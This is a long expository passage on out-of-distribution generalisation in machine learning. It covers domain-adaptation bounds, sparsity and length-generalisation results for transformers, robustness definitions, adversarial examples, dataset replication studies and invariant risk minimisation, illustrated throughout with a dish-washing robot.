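| patterned crockery (concept shift) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

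All three bounds are correct but useless, because a coin toss would have a risk of 0.50. In the kitchen with patterned crockery, the discrepancy is zero because marks occur as often as before. The deterioration appears only in λ, so the team could not have detected it from unlabelled photographs, however many they collected.

The bound guarantees nothing in the corner-pixel example. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" never disagree on the training images, where the corner is always red, and always disagree on the test images, where it is yellow. The discrepancy is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though "cat" makes no mistakes on either distribution and λ is zero. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the bound requires too much similarity, because some rule can nearly always tell the two distributions apart in the cases people care about. A version in Tian (2024), *Lecture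 2*, uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This is also 1, because a yellow corner never occurs in training and always occurs in testing.

A bound of this form must hold for every rule in the class with the same training risk. Because "cat XOR pixel colour" has a training risk of 0 and a test risk of 1, no proof can bring the bound below 1 for rules with a training risk of 0. A useful bound must therefore take into account which of the two rules the learner chose.

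### When no learner can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common assumptions: that the distributions of unlabelled inputs are close, that some rule in the class has a low error on both distributions, and that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning each input keeps its chance of each label. It proves that if either of the first two fails, the other two are not enough for any algorithm that gets no labels from the test distribution.

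The corner pixel shows how learning can fail when the distributions are far apart. The correct rule could be "cat" in one world and "cat XOR pixel colour" in another. Within each world, some rule in the class is perfect everywhere and each image always has the same label. The learner receives the same labelled training images and unlabelled test images in both worlds, so it gives the same answers. But every test answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the learner's test error is at least 50% in one of them.

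A small discrepancy is not enough either if no rule in the class works on both distributions. Suppose a sensor measures grease on a scale from 1 to 100, all the training plates have odd readings, and all the test plates have even ones. The class contains only thresholds, such as "dirty if the reading is above 40". Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive readings, which contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even values, so the discrepancy is at most 0.02. If every training plate is dirty, the test plates could be all dirty or all clean. Both possibilities count as covariate shift, since no reading occurs in both sets, and nothing in the training data shows which one holds.

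Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even when the assumptions are very strong and a small class contains a perfect rule for the test distribution, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also identifies settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the test distribution, such as unlabelled photographs from the new kitchen. The number of labelled examples required then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

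### Cases that were rare in training

Aaronson and his co-authors instead assume that the correct rule is the same on both distributions and that nothing common in testing was almost absent from training. They measure the second condition with the weight ratio, a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation. For an error tolerance ε, the weight ratio ρ is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least ε.

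If a learned rule has a test risk of ε or more, then "the rule makes a mistake" is one of these events, so its probability in training is at least ρε. The ordinary PAC guarantee therefore carries over if we replace ε with ρε. For a finite class with a perfect rule, the number of examples becomes

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ρε).

The table uses the class of about a million list rules for plates, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 as before.

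| Weight ratio ρ | Training plates that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1,690 |
| 0.5 | 3,370 |
| 0.1 | 16,900 |
| 0.01 | 168,600 |
| 0 | no number suffices |

Suppose glass plates make up 1% of the training distribution and a new home has only glass plates, similar to the ones in training. The weight ratio is 0.01, so 168,600 training plates guarantee a risk of at most 1% in that home. About 1,690 of those plates would be glass, the same number the team would need if it trained on glass alone.

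The theorem still applies when a small share of the dishes is new. If wooden bowls never occurred in training but make up 0.5% of the dishes in an otherwise familiar kitchen, at least half of any event with a probability of 1% must consist of familiar dishes. The weight ratio is then about 0.5, and 3,370 plates are enough. If bowls make up 2% of the dishes, the ratio is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The corner pixel also gives a ratio of zero, since every test image has a yellow corner and no training image does.

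### Rules that ignore what changed

Aaronson and his co-authors deal with the pixel by taking into account which features a rule uses. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features. Assume that the correct rule is k-sparse, and let d be the VC dimension of the rules that a learner could build from any k chosen features. The number of training examples required is

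m ≥ C × (d + k ln n) / ε × ln(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that makes no mistakes on those examples then has a risk of at most ε on any test distribution that meets one condition. The features used by the learned rule, together with those used by the correct rule, must have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way, even if the two distributions never produce the same input.

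The proof relies on the fact that whether the two rules agree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in the new setting, the rules disagree equally often in both. The PAC guarantee limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in the new setting.

The term k ln n comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For yes-or-no features and rules that use two of them, the formula for finite classes gives about 1,890 examples with a thousand features and 3,270 with a million, again for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

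A guarantee requires the training and test distributions to match on the features that the learned rule uses, including any that the correct rule ignores. The rule "cat XOR pixel colour", for example, fails when the corner pixel turns yellow, even if the animals look the same as before. Different rules that fit the same data therefore have guarantees for different sets of test distributions.

This means a developer can check only part of the condition. After training, they can see which features the learned rule uses and compare the joint distribution of those features in the training data and in unlabelled test data. They cannot do this for the correct rule without knowing which features it uses. The theorem also does not help when a relevant feature shifts. In the kitchen with rinsed plates, where marks become rarer, the version of the theorem for imperfect rules gives a bound of about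 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 from domain adaptation.

In the paper's small experiment with US census data, the researchers trained models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on people in Texas. A penalty on nonzero weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns each model used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
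|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest models did much worse in Texas, although nothing in the Californian results indicated that they would. However, a developer who chose the model with the best Californian accuracy, which had 449 columns, would have lost only about half a percentage point in Texas. The researchers describe the result as an association because they did not know which features the correct rule uses and could not check the theorem's condition.

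### Do the features bring "grue" back?

In the paper's version of the "grue" problem, the task is to predict whether emeralds and sapphires are green or blue. A learner restricted to one feature cannot choose "grue", which depends on both the date and the kind of stone, so the theorem covers later dates too. As before, this result depends on the choice of features.

The basis-independent version partly removes this dependence. It counts the directions a rule uses, where a direction is any weighted sum of the features. Suppose one device reports a plate's brightness and greasiness, while another reports their sum and their difference. A rule about greasiness uses one reading from the first device and two from the second, but only one direction with either device. This matters for neural networks, whose first layer usually computes weighted sums of all the inputs.

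This version needs a larger sample than the feature-counting version. For broad families of rules, including those that ordinary neural networks compute, the VC dimension is at most roughly proportional to the number of features n, and for some of these families that bound cannot be improved. Going from a thousand features to a million could therefore require about a thousand times as many examples, whereas the feature-counting version needed less than twice as many.

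Counting directions also no longer supports the original verdict on "grue". The date and the type of stone can be combined into one total, which is the number of years since 2000, plus 100 if the stone is an emerald. Until the end of the century, "grue" amounts to predicting green whenever this total is at least 30 and below 130. An emerald in 2026 scores 126 and is predicted to be green, while one in 2035 scores 135 and is predicted to be blue. The total is a weighted sum, so "grue" uses one direction, just as "green" does. The remaining difference is that "green" needs one cut-off and "grue" needs two, but those numbers are reversed for someone who starts with "grue" as a basic feature. The basis-independent version therefore answers the objection that coordinates are arbitrary up to rotation, but it does not solve Goodman's problem.

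### Must a model contain the true mechanism?

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue for a much stricter condition, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts of the representation, and the ways they combine, must correspond to those of the mechanism on every admissible input. A program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a curve fitted to examples of squaring is not, however closely it fits.

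Their main illustration uses networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can only compute functions made of straight pieces. With more training data it places the joints between the pieces better, but beyond the last joint its output continues in a straight line. A network that fits x² well between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3, so its output for larger x is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

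Networks with other units fail differently. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

The absolute value of x serves as a control because it consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner at zero extrapolates it with almost no error. Rocha and his co-authors conclude that the network must be able to represent the mechanism and the training data must reveal the relevant parts of it. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

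This explains the examples well, but the condition is not necessary for generalisation in the ordinary sense of low error on new cases. For x above 3, the straight line differs from x² by (x − 3)². At x = 3.1 the error is 0.01, which may be acceptable. If the task is only to say whether x² is greater than 4, the line gives the right answer at every distance beyond the training range, although the network never squares anything. The condition could be defended by pointing out that "x² is greater than 4" means the same as "the absolute value of x is greater than 2", which a ReLU network can represent exactly. But then whether the network contains the mechanism depends on how we describe the mechanism.

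The sparsity theorem provides another counterexample. A learned rule that classifies 99% of cats and dogs correctly and ignores the corner pixel is only an approximation, yet its error stays at 1% on images with yellow corners, which the training distribution could not produce. Rocha and his co-authors have a partial answer, because they apply their criterion to each quantity along the path by which the model computes it. A model that discards a feature before any fitted component can use it handles changes in that feature exactly. This is reasonable, but it reduces the criterion to a claim about which changes a model handles exactly.

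They also say that a continuous system would refute them if, with no thresholds applied to its outputs, it agreed exactly with the correct function under a shift chosen by an adversary, without getting worse. High accuracy on a particular shift would not count. The criterion therefore concerns exact generalisation and is nearly true by definition. It is most useful where a system chains many steps together, because small errors in fitted steps can accumulate or grow, while exact steps add no error.

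### Longer inputs

Length generalisation is the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. It is an unusually clear case of out-of-distribution generalisation because the shift is exactly defined. The training set contains only strings (sequences of symbols) up to some length, and the test set contains longer ones. The weight ratio is zero for these longer strings because none occurred in training, so any guarantee has to come from an assumption about the correct rule.

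Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, assume that this rule is not too complex. They give the learner unlimited computing power and every string up to length N with its correct label. The learner returns the simplest rule that fits, and they ask how large N must be for that rule to be correct at every length.

Consider all rules of complexity at most c. If two different rules in this set give the same labels to every string of length N or less, no learner can tell from those strings which is correct. If every two different rules disagree on at least one of those strings, only the correct rule fits the data, and the learner finds it. The required N is therefore the smallest length for which every two different rules disagree on some string of that length or less, and no other learning algorithm can succeed with a smaller N.

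A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and can be in only a fixed number of states. If it has c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. Checking whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones takes two states, so the seven strings of up to two symbols, including the empty string, suffice. A quus-like rule that reverses its answers from the 26th symbol onwards would give the same answers on all seven, but it would need dozens of states to count that far. The guarantee excludes such a rule by assuming a preference for fewer states.

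### Lengths that no program can compute

For some classes, a sufficient length always exists but no program can calculate it. Chen and his co-authors prove this for context-free grammars, sets of replacement rules like those that define the syntax of most programming languages. Suppose a program could calculate a sufficient length for any complexity c. We could then determine whether any two grammars allow exactly the same strings by calculating the length for the more complex grammar and comparing the two on every string up to that length. If they agreed on all of those, they would agree on all strings. But mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can answer this question for every pair of grammars, so the program cannot exist.

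A learner that keeps receiving longer strings will still settle on the correct grammar eventually. However, there is no general way to calculate when it has seen enough, even if the complexity of the correct grammar is known, because the required string length grows faster with that complexity than any function a program can compute.

Transformers have a similar limit. Researchers study them with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for theory of this kind. It also explains the existing guarantee that, if a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealised learner trained on longer and longer inputs converges on a solution that works at every length. The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must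 be.

Chen and his co-authors found such lengths for restricted programs with one or two layers. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable length exists for two-layer programs in general, and therefore none exists for transformers with two or more layers whose attention calculations become more precise as inputs get longer. They showed how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. An algorithm that could determine whether any two programs accept the same strings could also determine whether any such equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

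For transformers that store numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do, Yang and colleagues did find a computable length of training examples that is enough for generalisation. This length is exponential in the size of the program or transformer, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. They also cite an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, although training on 30 digits did allow generalisation to 60. This fits the idea that some minimum length is necessary and that a larger model does not make up for shorter examples.

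### A few long examples or many short ones

Chen's setting gives the learner every short string, which is unrealistic. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead give the learner a random sample of N strings of length up to K. They study fixed-precision transformers without position markers. These behave like automata that never return to a state after leaving it, so a string can cause only a limited number of state changes. Let C be an upper limit on that number when we run the learned and correct transformers side by side. If the two agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

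For random strings from an alphabet of s symbols, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N × a. Here a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. The table shows how many strings are needed for the same guarantee when s = 2 and C = 15, relative to the number needed with very long strings.

| Training length K | a | Relative number of strings |
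|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 48 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Doubling the length from 15 to 30 reduces the number of strings by a factor of almost 19,000, because most strings of 15 symbols end before they reach the states where the two transformers might differ. Doubling the length again reduces the number very little. Henry and colleagues also prove that the error does depend on N and K in this way for some tasks, and their experiments on small artificial languages support the prediction that longer strings can make better use of a fixed number of training symbols.

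The formulas for C are far too pessimistic for large models, though. With 16-bit numbers, 32 layers, attention heads of 64 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, both formulas give a length above 10^100, even if their unspecified constant is only 1. The result is better evidence about how length and sample size trade off than about how long a real model's training examples should be.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar order

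A model can learn to handle long inputs from much shorter training examples if its architecture already contains part of the rule. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, built a network that updates each position using only its neighbours, applies the same learned rule everywhere, and pushes its internal states towards a few discrete values so that small errors do not build up. After training on 16-digit addition, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

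Addition suits this design because each column depends only on two digits and a carry, so there are 200 possible cases. A hundred random 16-digit sums usually include all of them. Each column of a million-digit sum then matches a case in the training data, even though the sum as a whole is far outside the training distribution. The design would not help with a task whose rule changed from one position to another.

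Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, can work in a similar way. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) consider a model that has learned individual steps but has never been trained on the full task. For example, it might have learned to translate English into French and French into German, and then have to translate English into German. They prove that the average loss on the full task is at most the sum of the average losses on the steps, multiplied by a coefficient that does not depend on the number of steps. For steps of one token, this coefficient is at least 2, so twenty steps with an average loss of 0.001 each would give a limit of about 0.04 at best.

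The model can reuse what it learns at one step in every other step, so the part of the bound that comes from limited training data grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The losses can still add up, and Liang and colleagues give an example in which every mistake reaches the final answer.

Their main theorem assumes that the steps come from the training distribution and that only their combination is new. If the steps shift as well, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest difference, across all models in the class, between a model's risk on the training steps and its risk on the new ones. Like the discrepancy in domain adaptation, this term can be as large as the loss allows even when only a single irrelevant token changes.

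## Robustness as stability under stated changes

Researchers who study robustness usually specify a range of changes between training and use, then ask whether a system performs about as well under all of them.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specified interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the kitchens in which a robot works. A claim of robustness also needs a domain, which is the range of changes that count, and a tolerance, which is how far the target may move. The target T is robust if, for every change m in the domain,

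d(T, T_m) ≤ α,

where T_m is the target's value after the change, d measures the distance between the two values, and α is the tolerance.

The error of the dish-washing robot's rule "marked means dirty" rose by 0.04 with rinsed plates, by 0.02 after a party and by 0.30 with patterned crockery. If the tolerated increase is 0.05, the rule is robust to rinsing and parties but not to patterned crockery. If it is 0.03, the rule is not robust to rinsing either.

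The same definition covers three kinds of change that researchers often study separately.

| Kind of change | Typical domain | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | alterations too small for a person to notice | an attacker looking for this model's mistakes |
| Image corruption | fog, blur or noise at several fixed strengths | a formula that is the same for every model |
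| Natural shift | other hospitals, cameras or years | circumstances that nobody designed |

No model can be robust to everything. Freiesleben and Grote point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, any given model will fail on some distribution, so the user has to choose the domain in which the model should be robust.

### Whether robustness is a separate concept

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is distinct from generalisation. It clearly differs from in-distribution generalisation, which concerns an unchanging environment. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder to separate from robustness, but they object that the term leaves open which distributions a model must handle, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and whether the model must also do well in distribution. They add that robustness can apply to things other than performance, such as the explanation a system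 gives for a prediction. They also argue that robustness is a causal concept, because it describes what would happen if someone changed the modifier.

The objection about vagueness is weaker than it looks, because a claim of "OOD generalisation" becomes a robustness claim about performance once the change and the tolerance are stated. Suppose the team says that its robot generalises from the training kitchens to kitchens with rinsed plates, with at most 0.05 more error. This is the same as saying that its error is robust to rinsing with a tolerance of 0.05.

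Stability and good performance are different properties. A coin toss is perfectly stable, with an error of 0.50 in every kitchen. The error of "Always dirty" improves from 0.45 to 0.10 after the party, yet under the formula this change of 0.35 is a failure of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote call good in-distribution performance a necessary condition for robustness, but their formula does not require it. It is easier to defend their claim that analysing a model's robustness is only worthwhile once the model performs well in distribution.

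Stability can be a defect. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model produced similar highlights regardless of which model they were explaining. Robustness is therefore a broader concept than OOD generalisation, which also requires that the stable performance be good.

### Worst-case risk

Ordinary risk is an average, so rare failures hardly affect it. Worst-case risk replaces part of the average with a maximum. If individual inputs can change, let S(x) be the set of permitted versions of an input x. The worst-case risk of a rule h is then

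R_S(h) = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(h(x′), y) ],

where E is the average over inputs x and labels y from the training distribution. An attacker can choose the most damaging version of each input separately. If the whole distribution can change, let U be a set of distributions. The worst-case risk is then

R_U(h) = max over Q in U of (risk of h on Q).

The choice of U can determine which rule is best. The table gives the worst-case risk of three rules for the robot.

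| Kitchens in U | "Marked means dirty" | "Always dirty" | "Always clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| after a party | 0.17 | **0.10** | 0.90 |
| original, rinsed plates, after a party | **0.19** | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| rinsed plates, patterned crockery | 0.45 | 0.75 | **0.27** |
| all four | **0.45** | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Each of the three rules is the most robust for some choice of kitchens. Choosing U means choosing which new cases count, and the mathematics cannot determine that choice.

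Adding every mixture of the listed kitchens would not change these figures. A rule's risk on a mixture is a weighted average of its risks on the separate kitchens, so it can't exceed the largest of them. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theoretical work in which an adversary can choose only such mixtures. A guarantee of that kind would not cover the robot in a kitchen unlike any on the list.

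The set S(x) involves a similar choice. The formula keeps the label y while the input changes, so it assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer. Dimming the light does not make a clean plate dirty, but adding a smear of grease does. For photographs, one could choose the permitted changes by testing human viewers. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tests which distortions change people's accuracy. Reducing the contrast to 50% changed it significantly, while one setting of a distortion called eidolon made no detectable difference. This standard does not depend on any model, but it ties robustness to human eyesight.

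Training a model against a well-chosen set of possible distributions can help a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to handle a range of plausible target distributions. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and by 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of faces. On coloured handwritten digits, the gain was only 6.6%. The method allows for shifts in misleading attributes, which these benchmarks contain, so the results give little evidence about other kinds of shift.

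### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make image networks give wrong answers. A linear classifier shows how this is possible. It multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose all the weights have the same size, though some are negative. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out, and the total typically moves by about √3,072, or 55, times the effect of changing one number. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change move the total in the same direction, so it moves by 3,072 times that effect, about 55 times as far as with random noise of the same size.

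In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation they summed up as "features, not bugs". They altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing network would mistake it for a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures looked wrongly labelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned classes.

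On this account, a network that relies on such patterns generalises correctly within its distribution, but the same patterns make it easy to attack. This is good evidence that in-distribution generalisation and adversarial robustness can conflict. Freiesleben and Grote report that this account is now dominant and that it changes the task of defending a model. Developers would need to separate legitimate predictive features from illegitimate ones, and the training labels alone do not distinguish them. Existing defences tend to work only against particular attacks, and some may reduce ordinary accuracy.

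### Collecting ImageNet again

Accuracy can also fall when researchers try to change nothing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the same sources and gave similar instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 11–14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

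Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. Such overfitting should have made recent models gain less on the new images than on the old ones.

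Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how people had selected the images. For ImageNet, paid workers picked the candidate images that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the proportion of workers who picked it, and the average in the original test set was 0.71. The researchers used selection frequency to build three new test sets from the same pool.

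| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| take images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| take the most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same thousand classes, but accuracy varies by about 14 points depending on which one is used. Few people would have thought to list a change in how many workers must agree among the changes a model should withstand.

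The matched set was also probably harder than its designers intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure selection frequency exactly. With ten workers, an image that only half of all workers would select has a 12% chance of being selected by exactly seven. A pool with many doubtful images will contain many whose measured frequency is too high by chance, so matching the measured frequencies does not match the true ones. Some of the 11.8-point drop may therefore reflect a flaw in the comparison.

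### Accuracy on the line

The close relationship between old and new accuracy turned out to be common. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on many kinds of shift and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its in-distribution accuracy. The plots used a probit scale, which converts percentages into positions on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

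| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, new test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, new test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| satellite photographs from later years | 0.984 |
| wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for others |
| CIFAR10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The domain-adaptation bound limits how far the two accuracies can differ. It could not have been used to predict this result, in which they differ considerably but one can still be predicted from the other.

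Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model of how such lines could arise. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has a probit score of

(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

This is a linear function of s for any test set, so models' scores on two test sets fall on a line. If the new images are hard enough to lower every probit score by 0.4, a model with 95% accuracy drops to 89%, and one with 80% drops to 67%. More accurate models lose less accuracy, as they did on the new CIFAR-10 test.

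Miller and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers. Models fall close to the line if the direction of the shift is independent of them, and closer as the number of dimensions grows. An adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that moves them off the line, for the same reason that an aimed perturbation does more damage than random noise. This helps explain why adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training, need not help with natural shifts. The one adversarially trained CIFAR10 model that Recht and colleagues tested fell almost exactly on the same line as the others.

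### When the line fails

In one of Miller's own datasets, of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy at a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on new data. They also prove a lower bound on a linear model's error on new data under such conditions.

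The line may also reflect how researchers build benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious correlations. They show that the line disappears when these conditions hold, but most of the leading datasets they checked still showed it. If a spurious correlation holds equally well in the training and test data, relying on it does not lower a model's benchmark score.

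Average accuracy over a test set can also hide failures on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between the models' accuracy in the old and new settings was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a large subset in which the correlation was as negative as possible, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

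Both figures can be true. Suppose model A is correct for 75 of 100 new patients and model B for 85. A could still do better on the first 77 patients, with 70 correct to B's 65, if B is correct for 20 of the other 23 and A for only 5.

The algorithm searched for a reversal, so finding one is not surprising. The better evidence is that the reversal persisted in models not used in the search, even those with a different type of architecture. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. That claim is stronger than the correlations support, because they measure a tendency across many models and do not show that the top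 one comes last.

Results from 2026 also depend on what researchers measure. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods for removing spurious correlations do well on benchmarks with one simple, strongly shifting clue, but may lose their advantage when shifts are subtle. The amount of data also matters. On coloured digits, an ordinarily trained model was 13 points less accurate than one given no colour information when each had 500 examples, but only 3 points less accurate with 2,000. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines how well 56 models detect OOD inputs, not how well they classify them. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to about 76%, then declined slightly.

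### Comparing the measures under one protocol

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, call OOD generalisation "a generally ill-posed problem", meaning that it has no definite answer until someone restricts the new distribution. Research groups had therefore used different proxies for it, such as resistance to attacks or corruptions, and had rarely compared them under the same conditions.

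Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine image-recognition architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. They paired 36 existing datasets in 172 ways, with one dataset in each pair for training and the other for testing under a natural shift. They also applied 17 types of corruption at five strengths. The table shows how well each measure predicted a network's error on the shifted data.

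| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| error on ordinary test data | the best predictor that needs only the training distribution |
| error on corrupted images | a strong predictor, but adds little to ordinary error |
| error under adversarial attack | a weaker predictor, and adds almost nothing |
| calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | not predictive |
| uneven performance across groups of images | not predictive of error, but indicates calibration on new data |
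| error on other shifted datasets | the best predictor overall, and adds substantially to ordinary error |

For the dish-washing team, this supports testing in several unfamiliar homes over simulating fog or attacks in the old ones.

Only some pairs of datasets showed a linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data. In other pairs, networks with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy differed widely on the new data, all networks failed on it, or no pattern was visible. Better calibration was associated with higher accuracy under shift in one wildlife task and with lower accuracy in a satellite task.

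Wenzel and colleagues, like Jang, say that the research programmes share a goal. Their results count against the stronger claim that the programmes measure the same property. In a statistical analysis, they needed four factors to account for the measures. Resistance to attacks and corruptions shared a factor with ordinary accuracy, while performance under natural shifts, calibration and evenness across groups each required its own. However, the study mostly compared networks with ordinary fine-tuning, so it does not show what would happen to the other measures if developers perfected one.

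The study also never found a pair of datasets in which better in-distribution accuracy systematically led to worse accuracy on new data. This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray result, but Wenzel and colleagues tested whole datasets and warned against drawing general conclusions from test sets built to expose failures. The X-ray subset is such a test set, though it consists of 55,000 real images. Whether the models generalise to the new hospitals depends on whether the standard is average accuracy or accuracy for each large group of patients.

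More recent work tries to predict accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for doing so, including one that checks how often different networks agree. The original theory behind this method requires well-calibrated networks, but on the RxRx1 dataset the method ranked performance almost perfectly despite poor calibration, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Agreement can still be misleading if networks make the same mistake. For example, two networks that had both learned "cat XOR pixel colour" would agree about every image with a yellow corner and be wrong each time.

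## Causality as what stays the same across environments

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts. It may misclassify a cow on a beach, because it can label nearly all the training photographs correctly by checking whether the background is green. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) takes this example from earlier work by Sara Beery and colleagues. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, one that helps prediction in training but may vanish or reverse elsewhere.

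One proposal is that a model should rely only on relations that hold in every environment. An environment is a setting with its own distribution, such as one country or one hospital. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable clue. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards this information. The theory of causation helps explain which relations should stay the same.

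### What an intervention leaves alone

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and some random noise, and no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. We can adapt an example from Arjovsky and colleagues to the dish-washing robot, which now has to predict how greasy a plate is:

- oil used in cooking = noise with variance v
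- grease on the plate = oil + noise with variance v
- sensor reading = grease + noise with variance 1

All three quantities are differences from their averages, so they can be negative. The equations run from cause to effect, so using more oil raises the sensor reading, but tampering with the sensor does not make the plate greasier.

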